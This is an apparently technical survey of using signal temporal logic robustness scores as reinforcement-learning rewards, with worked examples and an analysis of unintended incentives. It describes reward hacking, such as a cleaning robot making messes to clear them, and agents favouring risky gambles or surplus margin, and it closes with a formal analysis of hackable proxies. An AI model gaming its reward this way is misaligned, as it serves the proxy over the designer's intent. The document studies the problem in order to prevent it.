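# Temporal-logic robustness scores as training objectives for agents

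## Temporal-logic formulas, robustness scores and rewards

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or the voltage in a circuit. For example, a designer can write an STL formula that requires a robot to reach a charging station within a minute and stay at least two metres from every wall on the way. Each run of the robot either satisfies or violates the formula, and STL has a fixed rule for computing by how much. The result is a single real number called the robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Engineers first used the score to check simulated machines. Since about 2015, researchers have also used it to train agents, in place of numerical rewards that designers write and adjust by hand.

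### Three ways to state an objective

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step t, the agent is in a state sₜ (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed) and takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function r gives the agent a number, r(sₜ, aₜ). The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], which is the average over many runs of the sum of all rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The rewards are the learning algorithm's only information about what the designer wants.

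Most designers write r themselves, usually as a weighted sum of terms that they tune by trial and error until the agent behaves as intended. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives two examples for a task in which a simulated arm with three joints must bring its tip to a goal and avoid two obstacles. The first reward is 5 when the tip is within 0.2 of the goal, −2 when it is inside an obstacle and 0 everywhere else. The second is −c₁·d + c₂·(d₁ + d₂), where d is the distance to the goal and d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the obstacles. The weights c₁ and c₂ set the trade-off between reaching the goal and avoiding the obstacles, but the task doesn't determine their values. On an open plane, a tip far from the goal and both obstacles is about equally far from all three, so each further unit of distance adds roughly 2c₂ − c₁ to the reward. If c₂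 is more than half of c₁, the agent can get more reward by moving far enough away than by reaching the goal.

A learned reward model is fitted to data instead of written by hand. People compare pairs of trajectories or demonstrate the task, and an optimiser fits a function, usually a neural network, that rates the preferred or demonstrated behaviour above the alternatives. Learning a reward from expert demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Nobody has to state the requirement explicitly, but this also means that it can't simply be read off the fitted network.

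The designer writes the requirement as a formula, and a fixed rule turns it into a reward with no c₁ or c₂. For the arm, Li and colleagues write, in symbols, "eventually always within 0.2 of the goal, and always outside both obstacles". This means the tip must at some point come within 0.2 of the goal and stay there for the rest of the run, and it must never touch an obstacle.

### The language and its score

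The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, an inequality on the state of the form f(s) ≥ 0. For example, the requirement x ≥ 3 is written as x − 3 ≥ 0. The value of f(s) is the predicate's margin. At x = 5 this predicate holds with a margin of 2, and at x = 1 it fails with a margin of −2.

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, build all formulas from predicates with three operators:

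φ ::= predicate, or "not φ", or "φ and ψ", or "φ until{a–b} ψ"

Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas already built, and a–b is a time interval measured from the moment of evaluation. The other common operators are abbreviations. "φ or ψ" means "not (not φ and not ψ)", and "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". Papers write "eventually" as F or ◇, "always" as G or □, and "until" as U.

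Each construction has a yes/no meaning and a score. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the score of φ on a given trajectory at time t. The score of the whole trajectory is ρ(φ, 0).

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Score at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(sₜ) ≥ 0 | f(sₜ), the margin |
| not φ | φ does not hold at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
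| always{a–b} φ | φ holds at every t′ from t+a to t+b | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| eventually{a–b} φ | φ holds at some t′ from t+a to t+b | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| φ until{a–b} ψ | ψ holds at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds at every t″ from t up to but not including t′ | maximum over t′ of min(ρ(ψ, t′), minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over those t″) |

The minima and maxima in the robustness score come from Boolean logic. If true is +1 and false is −1, "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum and "not" is a change of sign. Donzé and Maler define the yes/no meaning of a formula this way. To get the score, they change one line of the definition so that a predicate contributes its margin instead of the margin's sign.

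A robot on a line makes the arithmetic concrete. It starts at x = 0, must reach x ≥ 3 within five steps, and must keep x ≤ 6 throughout:

eventually{0–5} (x ≥ 3) and always{0–5} (x ≤ 6)

Suppose a robot must eventually reach x ≥ 3 and always keep x ≤ 6, and its positions at steps 0 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4 and 3. The margins of x ≥ 3 are −3, −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and "eventually" takes the largest, 1. The margins of x ≤ 6 are 6, 5, 4, 2.5, 2 and 3, and "always" takes the smallest, 2. "And" takes the smaller result, so the trajectory scores min(1, 2) = 1. A robot that stops at x = 2 scores −1 because it falls one unit short. A robot that overshoots to x = 6.5 scores −0.5, regardless of its score on the first clause.

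The score for this formula depends only on the furthest point the robot reaches, m. It equals min(m − 3, 6 − m), which has its maximum of 1.5 where the two terms are equal, at m = 4.5. A run that turns back at 3.5 also satisfies the formula but scores only 0.5, so training on the score gives the agent an incentive to continue to 4.5 that the yes/no requirement does not.

Temporal operators can be nested. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) use the example of a ten-minute patrol that must visit region A (between 5 and 6 on a line) and region B (between 1 and 2) at least once in every three-minute window. In STL this is "always{0–7} (eventually{0–3} in A, and eventually{0–3} in B)". The outer window ends at minute 7 because the last three-minute window starts then. Of the two trajectories they plot, one scores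 0.35 and the other, which fails to visit B in the first three minutes, scores −1. Each region is one unit wide, so no trajectory can score above 0.5, the margin at a region's centre. A score of 0.35 means that the first trajectory came within 0.15 of the centre of each region in every three-minute window.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether the first predicate must still hold at the end point, the step where the second begins to hold. For the same six positions and the formula "x ≤ 2.5 until{0–5} x ≥ 3", the robot is at 3.5 at step 3, a margin of 0.5 for the second predicate. The margins of x ≤ 2.5 over steps 0 to 2 are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the score without the end point is min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, since no other step gives more. If the first predicate must also hold at the end point, the formula is impossible to satisfy, and the same trajectory scores −1. The difference has no effect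 on a continuous signal, but on the discrete steps of reinforcement learning it can flip the sign, as it does here. Donzé and Maler include the end point in their yes/no definition but leave it out of their score. Li and colleagues also leave it out, while *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) includes it. The table above leaves it out in both columns.

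Recent papers often misprint the recursion, so it helps to check a copied version against the 2010 original. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) swaps the two halves of "until" in the score, so the goal would have to hold from the start. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) drops the minimum that joins those halves. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) prints "and" as a maximum, so the line robot could stay at 0 for the whole run and score max(−3, 6) = 6. The standard survey of the field, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018), defines the margin of x < c correctly in the text but reverses its sign in a table three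 pages later. The code behind these papers may be correct, but anyone who implements the printed formulas will reproduce the errors.

### What the number guarantees

A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that the trajectory violates it. A score of zero can mean either. For example, at x = 3 the predicate x ≥ 3 holds and its negation fails, but both score zero.

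The size of the score also gives a guarantee. If a trajectory scores r, any other trajectory whose margins all differ from the original ones by less than |r| gets the same verdict. Donzé and Maler state this as a theorem, reformulating a result from Fainekos and Pappas's *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. A minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, and flipping a sign doesn't alter the size of a change. So if every margin changes by less than |r|, the score also changes by less than |r| and cannot change sign. The line robot scored 1, so it would still have satisfied the formula if sensor noise or a gust of wind had shifted each of its positions by less than 1.

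The recursion gives a safe lower bound on the disturbance a trajectory can tolerate before the formula's verdict changes, but the trajectory may tolerate more. For example, "x ≥ 3, or not x ≥ 3" is always true, so no disturbance can make it false. Its score is still the distance between x and 3, which shrinks to zero at x = 3. The bound depends on the formula's wording as well as its meaning. Kapoor and colleagues accordingly describe the score as an approximate measure of the distance to a change of verdict.

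Timing also affects the score only through the formula's time windows. The line robot gets the same 1 for touching x = 4 at step 4 as at step 2, and a brief visit scores as much as a long stay. Donzé and Maler defined a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed. Researchers who train agents have mostly used the spatial score.

### How STL differs from linear temporal logic

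Much of the literature on logic and learning uses an older language, linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. LTL has the same "always", "eventually" and "until" operators, so the two languages are easy to confuse. An LTL formula ranges over propositions that are true or false at each position in a sequence, and the positions are ordered but not timed. LTL can therefore require that a robot visit A before B, but it cannot directly require that the robot reach B within forty seconds of A. In discrete time one can chain its "next" operator, once per step, though Bartocci and colleagues note that this becomes cumbersome for long delays. In its standard reading, an LTL formula also gives no margin by which it is satisfied or violated, so there is no robustness score to maximise.

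The two logics therefore lead to different training methods. Researchers who start from LTL usually translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the agent's progress through the task, and reward the agent when the automaton advances. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that STL's time bounds make this translation difficult, and so success with LTL automata is weak evidence about how well robustness scores work for training.

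Some logics fall in between. Li and colleagues designed truncated linear temporal logic, which has STL's predicates and scores but doesn't require time bounds. They gave the example of a robot learning to put a beer in the fridge. The task only requires the robot to open the door, place the bottle and close the door. A designer who has to set a deadline for each step may pick one the hardware cannot meet, and training then fails on a task the robot could have done. Later papers largely avoid this problem by letting STL's intervals run to the end of the trajectory, and experiments with the truncated logic count as evidence on robustness scores for most purposes. Other papers use a reduced form of STL, so a paper with "STL" in its title may cover only part of the logic. Kapoor and colleagues use no time bounds, and the grammar in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning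 Control* (2026) has no "until".

### From monitoring to reward

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check the output of simulators automatically. In a typical requirement, the absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6 and, whenever a trigger fires, must fall below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. Software can turn a formula for this requirement into a monitor that checks whether a recorded signal satisfies it.

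A yes/no verdict proved too coarse for physical systems. If the requirement is x ≤ c, a value slightly above c and a value far above it both count as violations, and Donzé and Maler objected that this discards the information an engineer most needs. Models contain guessed parameters and simulators make numerical errors, so a small correction may remove a marginal violation but will not remove a gross one. Donzé and Maler's remedy was the robustness score, which Fainekos and Pappas had already used for the same purpose. Fainekos and Pappas thought of it as the distance from a behaviour to the boundary of the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula.

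The robustness score is also quick to compute. To score "eventually" with no deadline, a program starts at the last time step and works backwards, keeping the larger of the current margin and the best one so far. For the line robot, the running values are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Deadlines require a more sophisticated sliding-maximum algorithm, but Donzé, Ferrère and Maler showed in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* that computing time still grows only linearly with the length of the signal. Speed matters in training because an agent may produce many thousands of trajectories, each of which needs a score.

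Jones and colleagues introduced the robustness score to reinforcement learning in 2015. They compared two objectives, maximising the satisfaction probability (the share of a policy's runs that satisfy the formula) and maximising the average robustness score over all its runs. The two can favour different policies, and researchers have been divided over which to use ever since.

They also ran into a difficulty that every later method has had to deal with. Standard algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, each of which depends on the current state and action, but a robustness score depends on the whole trajectory. Aksaray and colleagues point out that the current state is therefore not enough to determine the right action, and that there is no score until the trajectory is complete. For example, an agent at x = 2 that must visit x > 3 before a deadline should hurry if one step remains but may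 wander if a hundred do. Both groups responded by including a window of the agent's recent past in its state, which made the space it had to learn over much larger.

### The case for scores as rewards

This line of work began with the complaint that hand-shaped rewards have no fixed relation to what the designer wants. Li and colleagues observe that a policy can maximise such a reward without satisfying the specification behind it. They repeat a well-known example in which a cleaning robot, rewarded for each mess it clears, may learn to make messes first. Kapoor and colleagues give the same problem, reward hacking, as their reason for turning to STL. A robustness score above zero means that the run met the requirement, whereas a total of, say, 140 points under a hand-shaped reward has no such meaning. The score does not ensure that the formula captures the designer's purpose, however, and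 an agent can exploit a mismatch between the two just as well.

Formulas also combine easily. To make the line robot return to x ≤ 1 by step 10, the designer adds a clause with "and". The score becomes the minimum of three terms instead of two, and the first two need no rebalancing. Each clause keeps its own score, so after a failed run the designer can see which clause failed and by how much. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues call this interpretability, and they also value being able to redefine a formula without changing the environment or the learning algorithm. Finding out whether designers read and write formulas correctly requires evidence about people, however tidy the language is.

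Perhaps the most attractive promise of robustness scores is that they need no weights, since tuning weights takes time and, on a physical robot, causes wear and breakages. Li, Ma and Belta (2017) start from this problem in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. The promise is only partly true, because a minimum compares margins directly and so depends on their units. Kapoor and colleagues train a controller to balance a pole on a cart with the formula "always (|x| < 0.1 and |θ| < 12°)", where x is the cart's displacement and θ the pole's tilt. As they note, the score can never exceed 0.1, because that is the largest margin the cart's position allows. With the angle in degrees, the tilt therefore affects the score only when it is within a tenth of a degree of the limit. In radians the same limit is about 0.21, and the tilt begins to affect the score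 at roughly half of that. The same runs satisfy both versions of the formula, but the scores rank them differently, so the choice of units acts as a weight. Some methods also use explicit weights. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas to trigger the transitions of reward machines, small automata that track progress through a task and give rewards accordingly, and when several machines run at once the total reward is a weighted sum.

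A score is also graded, so an agent that has not yet succeeded can still learn from it, which it cannot do from a yes/no reward. The line robot that stops at 2.9 and the one that never moves both fail, but they score −0.1 and −3. Jones and colleagues extend the argument to formulas that no policy can satisfy. The satisfaction probability is then zero for every policy, so an algorithm that maximises it may return any policy, while one that maximises the score returns the policy that comes closest. The score also distinguishes between trajectories that satisfy the formula. In their navigation example, a trajectory that passes through the centres of the required regions scores 0.3, while one that clips the edge of a region scores 0.05. How much a learner gains from this grading is less clear than it first appears, because the minima and maxima usually let a single moment of the trajectory set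 the whole score. Much later work tries to smooth them for that reason.

Finally, the designer can train the agent with a formula and then use the same formula to check it on new trajectories, with monitoring tools that predate their use for rewards. A hand-shaped reward offers no comparable test, since a high return shows only that the agent collects the reward well. Some recent work separates the two uses. Bozkurt and colleagues derive their rewards from an automaton built from the STL formula and use the robustness score only for evaluation. Jagabathula and colleagues turn the formula into a tube, a region of allowed states that moves with time, and reward the agent for staying near its middle, without computing a robustness score during training.

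## Mathematical analysis: what maximising the score favours

A formula that states exactly what the designer means can still give the agent unintended incentives. The formula only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that violate it. Its score also ranks the runs within each group, and training averages that score over many runs. Both the ranking and the averaging add preferences that the formula doesn't express, and simple arithmetic is enough to find them.

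### Average score against satisfaction probability

The line robot scores min(m − 3, 6 − m), where m is the furthest point it reaches. Suppose the agent can learn one of two policies. A careful policy always turns back at 3.2, so every run satisfies the formula and scores 0.2. A fast policy stops at 4.5 in half of its runs, for a score of 1.5, and skids to 6.5 in the other half, for a score of −0.5. The fast policy averages 0.5, so an agent that maximises the average score prefers it, although it violates the formula in half of its runs.

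Let p be a policy's satisfaction probability, g the average score of its satisfying runs, and l the average amount by which its other runs fall short. The policy's average score is pg − (1 − p)l, which exceeds a guaranteed score of c whenever p > (c + l)/(g + l). With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.7/2 = 0.35, so the fast policy could violate the formula in 64% of its runs and still have the higher average score.

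A high average score guarantees a minimum satisfaction probability only if the score has an upper bound. The line robot cannot score above 1.5 on any run, so an average of 0.5 implies a satisfaction probability of at least 0.5/1.5, or one third, and an average of 1.4 implies at least 93%. Without an upper bound, a few runs with very high scores can raise the average to any value, even if most runs violate the specification.

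Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfying the specification instead of expected robustness. They object that maximising expected robustness may favour policies that score very well on a few runs and violate the specification on many others. They state this objection in one sentence, without an example or experiment, but the arithmetic supports it.

Jones and colleagues argued in 2015 that maximising the average score is typically the more effective choice. For formulas of the form "eventually ψ", they give a theorem that the policy with the highest average score also has the highest satisfaction probability. Its main assumption is that places deeper inside the satisfying region, or nearer to it from outside, score at least as well as places further out. In the proof, they write the average as a version of pg − (1 − p)l and note that it rises with p. This is true while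 g and l stay fixed, but changing the policy usually changes them too.

The theorem has a small counterexample. A robot stands half a unit short of two goal regions and has time to try for only one. It can always enter the narrow region, where the best possible score is 0.2. The wide region allows a score of 1.5, but half the time the robot slides into a ditch on the way and gets no closer. This example satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, but trying for the wide region has the higher average score even though it fails half the time.

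Jones and colleagues also prove that their learning rule converges, given a discount factor below 1 and a suitably shrinking learning rate. For "eventually ψ", the rule sets a situation's value to the larger of its current score and the expected value of what follows. Leaving discounting aside, this is exactly right for satisfaction probability, where every reward is 0 or 1, but for scores the rule can converge to a value below the true average. Suppose an agent has already scored 0 and its later steps will lead, with equal chance, to a best score of 1 or −1. Since "eventually" takes the best score of the run, the true average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If chance decides the outcome more than one step ahead, the rule first averages 1 and −1 to get 0, then takes the larger of that and the current score of 0, which gives 0.

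Their experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Jones and colleagues used each objective to train simulated robots on a grid, then ran each trained policy 500 times. Aksaray and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with a different learning rule, on a reaching task and a patrol task. Each cell of the table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, followed by the average score.

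| Study and task | Trained on satisfaction | Trained on score |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, reach a region, then stay out | 1; 0.2287 | 1; 0.2617 |
| Jones and colleagues, patrol two kinds of region | 0; −0.6432 | 1; 0.1052 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, reach a region | 0.999; 0.523 | 1.000; 1.497 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, patrol two regions | 0.732; 0.084 | 0.936; 0.422 |

Training on the score did at least as well on both measures every time, and the patrols account for nearly all of the difference in satisfaction. A policy that maximised satisfaction probability would satisfy the formula at least as often as any other, so the zero in the table is a failure of training. Jones and colleagues explain that without the partial credit a graded score gives, the agent searches at random until it happens to complete a whole patrol.

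These are small tests, with one trained policy per objective in each comparison. The second patrol also gave the agent little opportunity to make up for failures with unusually large margins. Aksaray and colleagues treat the robot as sitting at the centre of a cell one unit wide, and each target region is a single cell, so every satisfying run scores exactly 0.5.

The experiments and the objection are compatible, because the objection concerns which policy is best with unlimited training, while the experiments show what a learner finds in 300 to 2,000 episodes. The average score should be the better objective when the agent rarely satisfies the formula by chance and the actions that add margin also make failure less likely. Small disturbances around a planned path meet the second condition, because the margin acts as a buffer. In the first task of Jones and colleagues, for example, a robot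 deep inside a region scores higher and is less likely to drift out. With no randomness, a policy produces a single run, so any policy with a positive average satisfies the formula every time. Problems arise when the agent can choose a gamble, such as a shortcut along a cliff.

An objective between these two is the probability that the score reaches a chosen threshold. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it for time robustness, but the definition also applies to ordinary scores. At a threshold of 0.2, this probability is 1 for the careful line robot and 0.5 for the fast one. At a threshold of 0.3, it drops to 0 for the careful robot, so the designer has to know how much margin a reliable policy can achieve.

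### Units

The pole-balancing example in the previous section showed that units can act as weights. Changing the units can also change whether maximising the score favours a policy that always satisfies a formula or one that often doesn't.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 2 metres from the walls and drive at 2 metres per second or less. A careful policy has a clearance margin of 0.2 and a speed margin of 1.5 in every run, so it scores 0.2, the smaller of the two. A reckless policy has margins of 1.5 and 1.5 in half of its runs but comes within 1.5 metres of a wall in the other half, so its average score is higher, at (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If the designer measures clearance in centimetres instead, the clearance margins are multiplied by 100. The careful policy's margins become 20 and 1.5, so its score rises to 1.5. The reckless policy's bad runs now score −50, and its average falls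 to −24.25. The same runs satisfy the requirements as before, but the careful policy now scores much higher than the reckless one.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that a score combining different physical units has no direct physical meaning, and attributes this to the standard STL definition. Researchers in falsification, who search for inputs that make a simulated machine violate a formula, ran into the problem early and call it the scale problem. Their searches lower the score instead of raising it, but compute it with the same minima and maxima.

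*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that must be moving faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the score is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). Engine margins are in the thousands and speed margins in the tens, so the score gives the search almost no information about speed while the engine margin is larger. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the engine margins 60 times larger.

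The researchers then measured the effect on a simulated car that had to keep its speed below a limit and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute. They multiplied the speed and its limit by various powers of ten, which left the car and the requirement unchanged. For one value of the limit, the falsification tool Breach found a violation in all 30 attempts with speed divided by 100, in 15 with the original units, and in none with speed multiplied by 10.

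Multiplying speed by 10 to make it similar in size to engine revolutions made the results worse. Over five values of the limit, Breach's average fell from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4, because the search began to focus on the engine clause, which its inputs could not violate. Zhang and colleagues raised the average to about 28 by treating the clauses as separate targets and choosing between them according to recent relative progress. The same problem can arise in training, where an agent tries to satisfy a formula rather than violate it. Violating "A and B" means achieving "not A, or not B", so an agent with two ways of satisfying a formula can also spend its effort on the one with the more promising score, even if it can never achieve it.

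*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* suggests dividing each margin by the known operating range of its signal, which makes the choice of unit irrelevant. A clearance margin of 0.2 metres over a 10-metre range becomes 0.02, as does 20 centimetres over 1,000 centimetres. The designer still has to choose the range, and doubling it halves the scaled margin. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) similarly rescales the whole score to lie between 0 and 1, and warns that a run with a lower rescaled score is not necessarily closer to a violation in absolute terms.

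Qian and Mitsch (2023) offer a more flexible remedy in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a hybrid-system model, which describes a controller's discrete decisions and the continuous motion that follows. After proving the model safe, they derive a formula that checks whether each of the agent's actions conforms to the model, and they score that formula with minima and maxima, much as STL does. The resulting score combines acceleration, speed and position in one number, though some of these matter more than others. For example, a car with better brakes than the model assumes technically violates the formula, but it shouldn't receive the same penalty as a speeding car.

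Their solution is to pass chosen margins through a scaling function C, which can be any function with C(0) = 0 that never changes the sign of its input. In one of their examples, a car that exceeds the limit by 2 gets −8 instead of −2, and one that exceeds it by 0.5 gets about −0.79. Minima and maxima of rescaled margins keep their sign, so the verdict doesn't change, but the ranking of runs can. Converting metres to centimetres is a scaling function under this definition, and it reversed the choice between the careful and the reckless policy. Rescaling is useful because it lets a designer state priorities openly, but those priorities are weights that someone has to tune.

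### Surplus margin

Most requirements have a point beyond which a larger margin brings no benefit. If a delivery robot has to stay 2 metres from a wall, its owner gains nothing when it stays 12 metres away, but the robot may well receive a higher reward under the robustness score.

The line robot only needs to reach 3, but its score keeps rising until 4.5. A fixed penalty of k per unit of distance cannot make it turn back at 3, because the score rises at the same rate just before and just after the goal. Up to 4.5, each further unit raises the score by 1 and the penalty by k, so the robot goes all the way to 4.5 if k is below 1 and never leaves 0 if k is above 1.

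An agent followed this incentive in a reaching task by Aksaray and colleagues, where the formula required x > 4 and y > 4 on a six-by-six grid. Three of the four cells in the goal region score 0.5, and the far corner scores 1.5. The policy trained on satisfaction averaged 0.523, so it nearly always reached only the nearer cells. The policy trained on the score averaged 1.497, almost the maximum. Both policies satisfied the formula in practically every run, so the extra travel only increased the margin by which they satisfied it.

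The problem is worse when a predicate has no upper limit. If the whole formula is "always at least 2 metres from the nearest person", the score is the smallest clearance minus 2, and on an open plain the best policy is to drive away for ever. Adding "and eventually within 1 metre of the charger" prevents this, because "and" takes the lower of the two scores and the charger clause can't score more than 1. Clearance beyond 3 metres then adds nothing. Joining the clauses with "or" takes the higher score instead, so reaching the charger scores at most 1 while staying 50 metres from people scores 48. Maximising the score can also reward vacuous satisfaction, because "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ" and the agent can score well by making φ false.

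The natural remedy is to clip the score, replacing it with min(c, score) so that margin beyond c adds no reward. Qian and Mitsch use c = 0, which ignores the score once the formula holds, because they expect an agent that is rewarded more deep inside the safe region to become too cautious to make progress. With c = 0 and a travel penalty below 1, the line robot stops at exactly 3. If training was free of noise, the robot has no buffer, and even the slightest disturbance in use can cause a violation. Setting c to 0.5 makes it turn back at 3.5.

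Clipping also discourages gambles. With c = 0.2, the careful line robot still averages 0.2, while the fast one drops to (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15. In general, a policy's clipped average equals c only if its runs score at least c with probability 1. So if c is positive and some policy always scores at least c, every policy with the highest clipped average satisfies the formula with probability 1.

If no policy is that reliable, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula in 90% of its runs and misses by 5 in the rest, while another misses by 0.4 every time. With scores capped at 0, they average −0.5 and −0.4, so the policy that never satisfies the formula scores higher. The designer could also set a lower limit on scores. As both limits approach zero, the objective approaches satisfaction probability, but the agent loses the partial credit that helped it learn the patrols.

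### Masking

A minimum depends only on its smallest input. If three clauses have margins of −3, −2 and −2, an agent that repairs the last two and reaches −3, 1 and 1 still scores −3. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They point out that when all the clauses have the same margin, the score rises only if the agent improves them all at once. An agent that explores by trial and error may take a long time to find such an improvement.

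The minimum depends only on the smallest margin, so it can miss losses as well as gains in the others. Moving from margins of 0.1, 5 and 5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 raises the score, though the robot loses nearly all of its buffer on two requirements to gain 0.1 on the other. Someone who only cares about the tightest requirement may accept that, but few designers would choose it if asked about each requirement separately.

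The effect is worst when one clause is impossible. Suppose a robot must reach a charger within a minute and stay 2 metres from every wall, but can get no closer than 5 metres to the charger in that time. Its score can't exceed −5. Clearance can't be negative, so the wall clause can't fall below −2 and never affects the score. The robot can therefore scrape along the walls without lowering its score. The advantage that Jones and colleagues claim for scores on unsatisfiable formulas thus applies only to the worst clause.

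Something similar happens over time, since "always" is a minimum over moments. Once the robot has come within 1.5 metres of a wall, the run scores at most −0.5, and passing every later wall at 1.5 metres does not lower the score further. A hand-shaped reward with a penalty for each step spent too close would penalise those later passes too. But because that reward is a sum, enough progress on one term can offset a violation of another, which a minimum prevents.

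Equalities are an extreme case. A requirement such as "acceleration equals −3" has a margin of zero when it holds and a negative margin otherwise. The score for clauses joined by "and" is their smallest margin, so including an equality caps the score at zero and hides how well the other clauses are satisfied. Qian and Mitsch therefore drop an equality from the minimum as soon as it holds.

For clauses in general, Varnai and Dimarogonas propose that any replacement for the minimum should have the shadow-lifting property: when all margins are equal and nonzero, raising any one of them must raise the score. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) proposes a stronger condition, that raising any margin should always raise the score. A replacement with either property has to differ from the minimum, and may no longer correctly identify which runs violate the formula.

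### The formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that shows which of these effects are serious. They compare a proxy, the reward used in training, with the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected proxy return. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

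J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. A change that leaves either one the same doesn't count. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the robot's possible choices of rooms. It sometimes gives two choices the same score when the owner prefers one, but it never gives the worse choice a higher score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

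Let the true objective be satisfaction probability and the proxy be the average score. The fast line robot has a satisfaction probability of 0.5 and an average score of 0.5, while the careful one has 1 and 0.2. The pair of objectives is hackable because the fast robot does better on the proxy but worse on the true objective. Masked gains only produce ties in the score, so they do not make a proxy hackable by themselves. Masked losses do if the designer cares about the hidden clauses, since the score can then rise while the overall result gets worse. Surplus margin counts as hacking if the true objective includes something the surplus uses up, such as time or energy.

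Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward is constant. Their theorem covers finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action, which excludes most robustness scores. But the simplest version of their argument requires only that both objectives are averages over runs. If one policy is best under both objectives and another is worst under both, the agent can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run. As the probability of choosing the best policy rises from 0 to 1, both averages rise in a straight line from worst to best. Any other policy therefore has the same true average as some mixture and the same proxy average as some mixture. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture with a probability halfway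 between theirs beats the policy on one objective and loses to it on the other. If the proxy is unhackable, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the proxy ranks all policies as the true objective does.

Both satisfaction probability and average score are averages over runs, so the argument applies to them. If the agent can produce any given run reliably, a reward can rank all policies by satisfaction probability only if it gives every satisfying run the same value and every violating run the same lower value. Partial credit, from which the agents learned their patrols, is therefore enough to make a score hackable. Clipping can't prevent this, although it can make the best policy under the proxy a good one.

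That difference matters more than the definition allows, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) calls the condition for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its definition as calling such a proxy hackable if the proxy's best policy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the fast line robot is the best policy under the average score, and the score correlates with satisfaction as required. The robot then counts as hacking relative to a reference policy that satisfies the formula in 80% of its runs, but not relative to one that satisfies it in 40%. A score clipped at a margin that some policy always achieves is not hackable under this definition, whatever the reference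 policy.

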